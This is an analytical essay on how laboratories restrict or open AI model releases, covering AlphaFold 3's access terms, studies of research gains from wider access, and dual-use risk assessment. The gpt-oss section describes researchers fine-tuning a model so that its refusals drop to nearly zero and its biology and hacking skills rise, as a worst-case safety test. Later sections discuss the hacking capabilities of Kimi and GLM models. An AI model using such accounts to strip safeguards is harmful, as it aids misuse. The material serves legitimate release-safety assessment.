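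AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind developed with Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Kahn (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that, in the developers' tests, the model correctly predicted 76 per cent of protein interactions with small molecules, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier software. Those interactions matter to drug companies because most drugs work by attaching to a protein.

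The developers described AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024 but published neither its code nor its weights. Outside scientists could use a free web server for non-commercial work, which limited them to ten predictions a day and a restricted list of small molecules. Isomorphic Labs had the full model. Kahn reported that it was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs and had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

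Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, objected in an open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody outside the companies could properly check the paper. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed it for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The scientists also argued that ten predictions a day were too few to test the broad claims made about the model. Users could not submit new drug-like molecules, although the paper presented predictions about such molecules as one of its main advances. The developers had supplied pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run, but the scientists expected that turning it into working software would take months.

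They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but complained that the developers had gained the prestige of a scientific paper while disclosing only as much as a company would in a product announcement. Some readers who commented on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) sided with Google. One pointed out that it could have kept everything secret or charged for each prediction, and another preferred a restricted publication to none.

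The protest worked quickly. After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. More than 1,000 people eventually signed. Google DeepMind also doubled the daily limit to 20 predictions, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

### The terms of AlphaFold 3's release

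According to a note by Isomorphic Labs, the release came on 11 November 2024, six months after the paper. Anyone could download the code for running the model under a Creative Commons licence that prohibited commercial use, but getting the weights required an application.

Under its request form for *AlphaFold 3*, Google DeepMind offers the weights only to applicants who work for universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, educational or journalism bodies, or government bodies, and who are not acting for a company. This group is wider than academia, but it excludes every commercial laboratory, including those doing basic research.

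Applicants give their name, country, work email address and employer, and a link to a website that confirms the employer exists. Google aims to reply within two to three working days and can refuse anyone at its discretion. The form does not ask applicants what they intend to study.

Successful applicants may not use the weights or the model's predictions commercially, including in research on behalf of a company, or train a similar structure-prediction model on the predictions. They may publish predictions, but the terms still apply to anyone who later uses the predictions, so a drug company cannot freely use a structure from a university's paper. Recipients may share the weights only within their own organisation. Google also puts a unique identifier in each file it sends, which could help it trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it. Meta had described no such precaution for LLaMA.

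Universities have applied these terms carefully. Monash University provides the *AlphaFold 3* code and reference databases on its computing cluster but not the weights, so that each user has to read the terms. In its guide, it recommends legal advice for any project that has or may have commercial interests. The University of Hong Kong requires each user to request a personal copy of the weights, although Google's form allows some sharing within an organisation. Many academic biologists work with companies or hope to found one, so they can find it hard to separate commercial from non-commercial research.

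By June 2026 Google DeepMind had loosened the terms for the code, listing Apache 2.0 on its *AlphaFold 3* code page, but the weights remained restricted. A company can therefore use the code but has to get weights from somewhere else. Google DeepMind applied similar conditions to AlphaGenome, a later model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Under Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, organisations again receive the weights at Google's sole discretion.

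### Whether the motive was biosecurity or business

Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of Nature, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when authors withhold code, "including the potential implications for biosecurity". The concern is that a model of how biological molecules interact might help someone make a more harmful toxin or virus. An opinion article in Undark read Skipper's remark as explaining this case, but noted that Google DeepMind had never explicitly cited biosecurity as its reason for limiting access.

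Google DeepMind's own assessment is evidence against that explanation. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published on the day of the launch, that the company could release the model safely. They found no material increase in risk over other readily available structure-prediction tools. During AlphaFold's development, the company had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. It had also compared the model with public resources such as the Protein Data Bank, an archive of about 200,000 structures that includes proteins from viruses. Griffin, Howard and colleagues distinguished AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of molecules a user already has in mind, from tools that design new ones. John Jumper, who led the work, told Kahn that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risk of bioweapons.

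The company made this assessment when it was releasing a web server, whose host can refuse requests. Griffin and colleagues planned a small trial of screening on the server to prepare for more powerful models. They did not say that downloadable weights would be equally safe, so biosecurity could still have been a minor reason for caution in May.

The November terms make it hard to believe that Google DeepMind restricted access mainly to contain a dangerous tool. A university employee with bad intentions could qualify for the weights within days, while a drug company with strict laboratory safeguards could not qualify at all. If containment had been the main aim, Google DeepMind would have had more reason to ask about each applicant's project than about the employer's tax status or business.

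The company had also initially defended the web server as a balance between research access and protecting commercial interests, according to a Nature report that Human Progress reprinted. Understanding AI recounts that Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's scientific work, told Nature that the company had to balance accessibility against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic Labs. The server's limits fit that account well, because they kept users from testing new drug-like molecules, the use closest to Isomorphic's business.

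### Boltz, OpenFold3 and the companies that paid

The restriction gave other groups a reason to reproduce the model, and the Nature paper described much of what they needed to know. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also built a version, Protenix. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 that November, the same month academics got the official weights.

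| Model | Developers | Release | Licence | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers | November 2024 | MIT licence | Similar to AlphaFold 3 in the developers' tests |
| Boltz-2 | MIT researchers and Recursion, a drug-discovery company | June 2025 | MIT licence | Better than Boltz-1 in the developers' tests |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of universities and companies | Preview in October 2025; training data and improved model in March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule tested; weaker on antibodies |

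All three allow commercial use. Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 does not do, so a drug company may prefer it even when the two predict shapes equally well. Several scientists praised Boltz-2 to Understanding AI, which also reported that the Boltz developers had since formed a company. They have promised to keep their models open and sell related services, but as a business they may later be tempted to restrict access.

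OpenFold3 took longer because its developers wanted to publish everything needed to train it again. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, co-founded the project in 2021 to reproduce the parts of AlphaFold 2 that Google DeepMind had kept private. In 2024 he told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that researchers could not study how AlphaFold 3 learns until someone released its weights or reproduced it.

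Reproducing AlphaFold 3 was expensive. Google DeepMind had supplemented the public experimental structures with tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's best predictions, and the OpenFold team had to generate a comparable set. In its October 2025 announcement, the OpenFold Consortium described a training set of more than 300,000 experimental structures and over 13 million synthetic ones. The project's business manager told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone had cost about $15 million.

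Drug companies supplied much of the support because they did not want to depend on Google, and Google's terms barred them from the official weights. Understanding AI calculates that the $17 million would come to about $460,000 for each of the 37 supporters if split equally, and judges this cheaper than licensing a model from a commercial supplier such as Isomorphic Labs. Members also get early access to new models and a vote on research priorities. R&D World lists Novo Nordisk, Bayer Crop Science, Outpace Bio and Cyrus Biotechnology among OpenFold3's early adopters. Drug companies had begun funding the project in 2022, before AlphaFold 3 existed, so the 2024 restriction strengthened an interest they already had.

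The copies are not exact. The OpenFold team aimed for a "bitwise reproduction", one that matches the original down to the last digit, according to a software description quoted in Drug Discovery Online (2025). Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, admitted in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that some differences remained. Sherman attributed them to small technical choices the original developers never wrote down. Stephanie Wankowicz, the lead author of the 2024 letter, told the magazine that earlier copies by other teams had come close to AlphaFold 3 but had not matched it exactly.

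The gap had narrowed by March 2026, when the OpenFold Consortium published an improved model and its training data. In the consortium's benchmarks, OpenFold3 roughly matched AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule. It still did poorly at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, a serious weakness for companies that develop antibody drugs. The consortium ran these comparisons itself, and a company working on one family of proteins would need to test the models on that family.

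Academics use the copies too, although they can apply for the original. Toolome's *Nucleo* entry describes a 2026 RNA structure prediction model that a Stanford group, working with Nvidia and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, built on Protenix. The group allows commercial use of the model. It could not have released a modified AlphaFold 3 this way, because Google prohibits recipients from publishing the weights and, according to Understanding AI, from fine-tuning them.

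The restriction may still have been worthwhile for Google DeepMind, because a short lead can be valuable to a business. Isomorphic Labs had commercial use of such a model to itself for at least four months, and the best copies took longer to appear. But if AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, the restriction would have provided little protection after 2024, because anyone could then download Boltz-1 without giving a name or an employer.

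### When an academic-only limit is likely to fail

The first thing to check is how easily people can copy a model. Weights that thousands of people hold as ordinary files can quickly become public, as LLaMA's did. An identifier like Google's may deter a recipient who fears being caught, but once the weights leak, it can only help trace the source. Hosting the model prevents this kind of copying unless someone steals the weights.

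Keeping a model on a server does not stop people from rebuilding it if its method is public. AlphaFold 3 was available only through a server when Chai Discovery released its version. A laboratory could withhold the method as well, but scientists would then have even less reason to trust its results, and a journal might refuse the paper. Nature let AlphaFold 3's developers keep their code private but still published detailed pseudocode so that others could in principle reproduce the work. A laboratory may therefore have to choose between scientific credit and a lasting restriction on who uses its model.

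Public training data makes a model much easier to rebuild. Both LLaMA and AlphaFold 3 relied mainly on data that outsiders could collect. The experimental structures behind AlphaFold 3 were free, but the OpenFold team spent millions of dollars recreating the predictions that supplemented them. Such costs can delay a university group for years. They are less of an obstacle to the drug companies that an academic-only rule excludes, since those companies expect to profit from the model and can most easily pay for a substitute.

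Private data can make exclusivity last longer, and drug companies are using it that way. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda are training a shared version of OpenFold3 on structures from their own laboratories, and they plan to keep it to themselves. According to Science News, each company trains a copy on about 4,000 to 8,000 of its own pairings of proteins and drugs. Apheris, a Berlin company, then combines the trained copies without seeing the underlying structures. Rivals can read how the training works and download the same starting model, but they cannot easily assemble an equivalent data set, because the five companies have never published these structures and only about 2 per cent of those in public databases include a drug-like molecule.

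## Estimating what wider access adds to research

An effective restriction stops some people from doing research with the model or tool. To estimate this loss, a laboratory has to compare the research people did with what they would have done under another policy, which nobody can observe. Economists address this problem by studying cases in which access to one tool changed while access to a similar tool stayed the same. The best-known case concerns laboratory mice.

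### Cheaper access to engineered mice

Biologists study human diseases in mice with altered genes. By the early 1990s they had three main ways to make these mice. The knock-out method deletes a gene, the Onco method inserts a gene that makes the mouse prone to cancer, and the Cre-lox method turns off a gene in a chosen tissue or organ. Patents covered all three, but the University of Utah never enforced its patent on the knock-out method, so scientists could get those mice cheaply. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on the other two methods and set strict terms.

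*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes those terms. A researcher who wanted an Onco or Cre-lox mouse needed a licence, had to report to DuPont every year on the experiments, and could not freely share mice with colleagues. DuPont also claimed a share of the revenue from any resulting product. Very few researchers or institutions signed. Some scientists passed mice around without a licence and risked a lawsuit. Making a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

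In July 1998 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice, and a similar agreement on Onco mice followed a year later. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

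Murray and colleagues used these agreements to measure the effect of cheaper access. When scientists create a new kind of mouse, they publish an article about it, and others who use the mouse usually cite that article. The study covered 2,171 such articles and their citations up to 2006. Only 130 described Onco or Cre-lox mice, and the rest described knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations, which the agreements did not affect.

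Comparing citations before and after the agreements would be misleading, because mouse genetics was growing anyway. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that here relies on the unaffected mice to estimate what would have happened without the agreements. For example, if citations to the affected mice rose from 10 a year to 15 while citations to the unaffected mice rose by 20 per cent, the affected mice would presumably have reached 12 without any agreement. The estimated effect would then be only the rise from 12 to 15, which is 25 per cent. The study's calculation also allowed for the age of each article and for lasting differences in popularity.

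This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the agreements. Murray and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the agreements, but with so few affected articles they could have missed a small one.

The agreements raised citations to the affected mice by an estimated 30 per cent. Most of the increase came from researchers and research topics with no earlier connection to those mice.

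| What the study counted | New to that mouse | Already connected with that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | Up 38% | Up 13%, not statistically significant |
| Institutions | Up 27% | Up 13%, weakly significant |
| Keywords describing the research | Up 26% | Slightly down, not statistically significant |
| Journals | Up 38% | Up 20% |

The American Economic Association explains why newcomers would respond most to wider access. A group that already has the mice and gets good results can keep using them, but a group with an untested idea from another field will hesitate to pay for a licence when the experiment may yield nothing.

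The two agreements also had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and after the agreement citations to them more than doubled in basic-research journals but did not change in applied ones. Onco mice had been easier to get, because a non-profit supplier distributed them in defiance of DuPont, but anyone who used them to develop a product risked a claim from the company. After their agreement, citations to Onco mice rose by 57 per cent in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones. This suggests that limits on who can get a tool mainly hold back basic research, while claims on the results mainly hold back applied research. The Cre-lox figure rests on only 28 articles, though, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain.

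A 30 per cent rise in citations to a mouse may overstate how much research wider access added. Scientists who could not get a Cre-lox mouse worked on something else, and the study did not measure what research they gave up when they switched to the mice. Some of the rise may also come from scientists disclosing use they had kept quiet about while it was legally risky.

One argument for restricting access is that people will create fewer tools if they cannot profit from them. In the journal version of their paper, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But DuPont had kept its most valuable customers. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that the Cre-lox agreement let NIH-supported researchers use the technology while DuPont could still earn money from commercial use. Aghion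 specifies in his lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), that the new terms covered internal research at non-profit institutions.

DuPont therefore ended up with a nearly academic-only policy. The study compares costly and cheap academic access, and is good evidence that a laboratory should not make universities pay heavily or sign away their results. It offers little evidence of how much more research DuPont would have encouraged by giving companies and independent scientists the same terms.

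### GitHub activity after LLaMA

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used the same method to study the release of Meta's first LLaMA model in February 2023. It compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to research papers on language models, excluding Meta employees, with about 4,800 contributors to popular software projects unrelated to AI. Habibi counted both groups' contributions on GitHub, mostly code changes but also reviews of other people's code, for 21 weeks around the release.

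Language-model researchers contributed less in the week after the release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks before levelling off. Habibi's estimates of the increase range from 40 to 140 per cent, depending on the method and the period. Academics made significantly more changes to public code. The estimate for researchers in industry was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

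The percentages make the increase look larger than it was. Habibi compared each researcher's activity with their own earlier average, so going from one contribution every four weeks to one a week counts as a 300 per cent increase. On average, each researcher made about 0.8 more contributions a week.

Habibi warns that it is difficult to say LLaMA caused the rise. The study has no data on who used the model, and the two groups' activity had already begun to diverge somewhat before the release. OpenAI also released GPT-4, a more capable closed model, less than three weeks after LLaMA. When Habibi ended the count the day before GPT-4 came out, the increase was smaller but still statistically significant. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but general excitement about language models in early 2023 could, because it would have affected AI researchers much more than other programmers.

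Even if LLaMA caused all of the increase, the study could not separate the effect of restricted access from that of open access, because the model leaked a week after it was announced and the researchers in the study could have used either an approved copy or a leaked one. The results offer some support for the idea that good weights stimulate research, but they do not show how much more research there would have been if Meta had dropped the application process.

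### AlphaFold 2 and the choice of proteins

In July 2021, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released a free online database of AlphaFold 2's predictions for about 350,000 proteins. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million. Because every scientist got access at the same time, economists can't compare scientists who had access with those who didn't, so they compare proteins instead. Their studies can show how a free tool changed research, but not how much science would have lost if Google DeepMind had limited access to academics.

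*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) examines 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. AlphaFold 2 gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure. Some proteins have high scores along the whole chain, and others along very little of it. If the predictions changed what scientists did, research after 2021 should have changed most for the proteins with high scores along more of the chain.

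The study measured research by counting the experimental structures that scientists deposited in the Protein Data Bank. After the release, proteins with a confident prediction for their whole length had 41 per cent more deposits than proteins with no confident prediction. Among proteins that already had an experimental structure, follow-up deposits were 64 per cent higher. These figures compare two extremes, and very few proteins are near the lower one, as the average protein had a confident prediction for 87 per cent of its length. Mohnen and Gans also compared proteins in the best-predicted quarter with those in the worst-predicted quarter, and found 14 per cent more deposits overall and 21 per cent more follow-up deposits. These smaller figures are better estimates of a typical effect.

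Mohnen and Gans estimated that the yearly chance of someone solving the structure of a previously unsolved protein fell by 31 per cent after the release of AlphaFold 2. But they also found a decline when they repeated the test as if the release had happened in 2016, so part of the fall had begun before AlphaFold 2. The unsolved proteins that scientists took on after the release were more often close relatives of solved ones.

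Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the cost of experiments. Determining a structure can cost $100,000 to $300,000, and a scientist who can look up a prediction of a protein's basic shape has less reason to spend that money. The prediction also makes it easier to study how a familiar protein changes shape or binds to a drug. Deposits showing these changes and interactions became more common, while deposits of entirely new kinds of structure became rarer. This could affect later AI models, which will learn from a larger set of experiments in which new kinds of structure are rarer.

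NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a digest of a working paper by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, reports a different result. Hill and Stein studied the wider literature on proteins between 2017 and 2024. Excluding papers that report structures, they found that publications about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to publications about solved ones. By 2024 the relative increase was over 35 per cent.

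Mohnen and Gans found that research moved towards familiar proteins, while Hill and Stein found that it moved towards new ones. Both can be right, because they counted different things. A cell biologist can use a predicted shape to study what an unfamiliar protein does, and publish a paper on it, without anyone determining the shape by experiment. Hill and Stein's count includes that paper, but Mohnen and Gans's main count does not.

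Hill and Stein disagree more directly with Mohnen and Gans about whether predictions replace experiments. If they did, we would expect experimenters to turn to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly, but Hill and Stein found little evidence of this. Mohnen and Gans think predictions have replaced some of the experiments that determine a protein's first structure. Part of the disagreement may come from how they grouped the data, since a fall in first structures is easy to miss when they are counted together with the much more numerous follow-up deposits.

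Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards previously unsolved proteins. They suggest that biologists must first establish which of these proteins matter in disease, so medicine could still benefit later.

Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* compares work that builds on AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology and with other major advances of the same period. It covers new structures, researchers' output, patents and clinical studies. The comparison with other advances is useful because scientists who adopt any new method early may be unusually productive anyway. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold 2, supported the work, but Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report. It describes its findings as "not conclusive". Because a developer has an interest in a flattering result, policymakers should give more weight to findings that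 researchers without such support have confirmed.

### Which models researchers choose

Another way to judge the value of open weights is to see how often researchers use them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Software then picked out the papers that had used a model in their research, excluding mere mentions and statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

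Dunivin divided the papers into those that used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, and those that used several. The single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers prefer, because papers with several families often compare models and may include an open one just for completeness. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of single-family papers used an open-weight family. The share using OpenAI's GPT family had fallen from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent.

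Open models have not all gained among scientists, which suggests that openness is not the main attraction. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0 per cent of single-family papers in 2025 to 8.6 per cent in 2026, and OpenAI's gpt-oss reached only 0.7 per cent. Some scientists do have good reason to value openness, because a researcher who keeps a copy of the weights can rerun an experiment years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

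After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. For open-weight models from other countries, the figures were 15.0 and 18.5 per cent, so researchers in China were not more attracted to open weights in general. Dunivin cites cost, performance, language and the availability of each service as likely reasons for their choices.

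Researchers who do not care about openness may still choose an open model because of its price. Someone classifying a million documents would have to pay a hosted service for every request, but might be able to run a small open model on a university computer. Supply matters too, because good Chinese models became available during these years and most of them happened to be open-weight. A cheap hosted model of the same quality might have suited many of these researchers just as well.

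The 44.0 per cent figure also overstates how many researchers needed the weights. Dunivin counted whole model families, and Qwen includes some models that Alibaba hosts without releasing the weights. Researchers can also use an open-weight model through a hosted service without downloading it. The study shows that open-weight models have become ordinary scientific tools, but not how much research would have gone undone without them.

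### What a laboratory can estimate for its own release

A laboratory cannot apply a percentage from any of these studies to its own model, but it can make a rough estimate by comparing the policies it is considering. If the choice is between academic-only and open release, it can ignore the research that academics would do under both policies. Open release adds the work of people whom the academic-only policy would exclude, plus any academic work that the terms of restricted access would prevent.

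The amount of research that wider access adds depends on how many more people it admits, what share of them would start a project, and what share of those projects could not go ahead with another model. Suppose that open release would admit 5,000 more researchers, that 10 per cent of them would start a project, and that 20 per cent of the projects need this model. Open release would then add 100 projects. If a rival publishes a similar model and the share of projects that need this one falls to 2 per cent, open release would add only 10. A laboratory should therefore redo the estimate whenever a strong competing model appears.

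Application records give a rough idea of how many more researchers would use a model if access were wider. A laboratory can record whom it turns away and why, and ask a sample of them what they had planned to do. It can then try some of those tasks on the best model they could already download, to see what access would have added. The records miss most people who know they are ineligible, since they seldom apply, and include many applicants who are merely curious. Meta received 100,000 requests for LLaMA, but the number of research projects behind them was certainly smaller.

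The laboratory should also ask which projects need the weights. A social scientist who wants to label interview transcripts may do just as well with free hosted access. A researcher who studies how a model represents facts internally probably needs the weights, or at least a hosted service that exposes the model's inner workings. If most of the excluded projects are like the social scientist's, the laboratory can gain much of the benefit by admitting more people to a hosted service, where it can still withdraw access.

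A laboratory that has more eligible applicants than places can get much better evidence by choosing among them at random and later comparing the research of those it admitted with that of those it did not. Because chance decided who got access, the two groups should be similar in other respects. Economists studying mice or LLaMA could only try to approximate this. To learn what companies and independent researchers would add, the laboratory would have to include them in the draw. It also has to run the experiment before it publishes the weights, because afterwards everyone can have the model and there is no comparison group.

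A laboratory should decide in advance what to count. Counting only papers would miss the newcomers and new subjects that made up most of the gain in the mouse study, and the shift towards familiar proteins that Mohnen and Gans found even as the total rose. GitHub activity shows up within weeks but is a poor measure of research quality. Citations are a somewhat better measure but take years to accumulate. In the mouse study, the increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43 per cent after that, so a laboratory that measured the benefit after only a year or two would probably underestimate it.

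## Assessing dual-use risk before a release

Besides estimating how much research a release would add, a laboratory has to estimate how much harm the release could do. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to do this beforehand, because it can't take them back. In a careful assessment, the laboratory names the harm it fears and the people who might cause it, measures whether the model could help them, and compares the model with tools they already have. It then tests versions that someone with bad intentions could make by altering the weights, and decides what result would stop the release.

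### The steps of an assessment

"Misuse in biology" is too vague to test, because whether a model helps an attacker depends partly on the attacker's expertise. An explanation of a standard technique may help a beginner but add nothing for a trained scientist, who may benefit from help that a beginner couldn't use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing each kind of attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers, so readers can't tell which attackers a reassuring result covers. Zhang recommends writing these assumptions down before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see its results.

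Laboratories measure a model's abilities in several ways. Automated tests are easy to repeat on every version, but they usually measure a harmless stand-in for the real task. Experts can also try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model. This is closer to what the laboratory wants to know, but the trials take longer, and nobody can run one on an actual attack.

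These methods detect danger better than they establish safety. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

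A laboratory estimates the marginal risk of a release by comparing it with existing tools, and the result depends on which tools the laboratory chooses. The comparison goes out of date whenever a rival publishes something stronger, so the laboratory should repeat it shortly before release.

Testing altered versions of a model matters most when its weights will be open. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 estimated possible harm by reporting how readily their models refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but a determined attacker could fine-tune it to stop refusing or to become better at the harmful task.

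Many large developers have published policies that link a measured ability to a response, such as limiting the model to verified users or not releasing it. Zhang notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep to these policies under pressure. A laboratory that picks its threshold after seeing the scores can easily pick one that the model stays below. Testers probably miss some of a model's ability, so the laboratory has reason to set the threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous.

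### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI went through all these steps before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied its risks in biology and cybersecurity. They left out the risk of AI improving itself because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level of that ability.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, millions of dollars' worth of computing and the ability to collect specialised data, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. In biology, it tested for harm involving less skilled people. Its safety policy rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice could not carry out the retraining that OpenAI simulated, but a skilled group could do it once and share the result with everyone. It therefore makes sense to judge an expertly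 altered model by how much it would help a novice.

The team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging the model's general ability. The team then trained versions to do as well as possible in biology and hacking, and kept all the altered models private.

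It compared them with three open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High in both fields.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable |
| Biology tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
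| Hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

For one new biology test, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that were not available online and added questions that required the model to find an error in one of the steps. Retraining improved the model's performance in biology, partly because it stopped refusing, but it still fell short of human experts at finding these errors.

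Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking ability. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early, and extra practice at hacking did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would have to attempt the professional-level challenges 367 times to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

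OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after hostile retraining. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

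The comparison with o3 supports that decision only if OpenAI had rated o3 correctly. It is also weak evidence about marginal risk, because o3 was a hosted model that OpenAI could monitor. Marginal risk depends on how gpt-oss compares with other open models, and for that comparison OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is a safer error than understating its risk.

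Other weaknesses could have led the team to underestimate the risk. They had fairly little specialised training data and gave the model only basic tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of it. On the new laboratory test, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models even before retraining. Wallace and colleagues thought the model added little overall, but warned that small advances can add up over successive releases. They gave no figure for an advance that would have been too large, so an outsider can't tell how close OpenAI came to holding the model back.

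### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well short of its High capability level in cybersecurity. About a year later, developers of open-weight models had to decide how to handle models with much stronger hacking skills.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reduced the new model's gain of 57.5 points by about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but that may make little difference to an attacker who can try again.

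In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praised Moonshot's frankness but cautioned that its account was a launch announcement, not a technical report. Outsiders could not check the numbers until the company published the weights in November, and even then they could test only the filtered model. To confirm the filtering's effect, they would also need the version that scored 90.5 per cent.

A test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, provides some independent evidence about the starting point. CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026. Moonshot used a different test, so the similarity to 33 per cent means little.

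The 81 per cent score is for the model as Moonshot published it. To meet the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, Moonshot would also need to know what the model could do after an attacker retrained it on hacking. There is reason to expect that retraining would restore some of this ability, because finding and exploiting software flaws relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The removal may still deter people who would use the model without retraining it.

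### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai took the opposite approach with GLM-5.3, which it introduced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but came third behind both at turning flaws into attacks.

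Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards, giving selected partners access in the meantime. The reporters Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, which it could enforce on its own service but not on downloaded copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* accordingly describes the precautions as temporary, unlike the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

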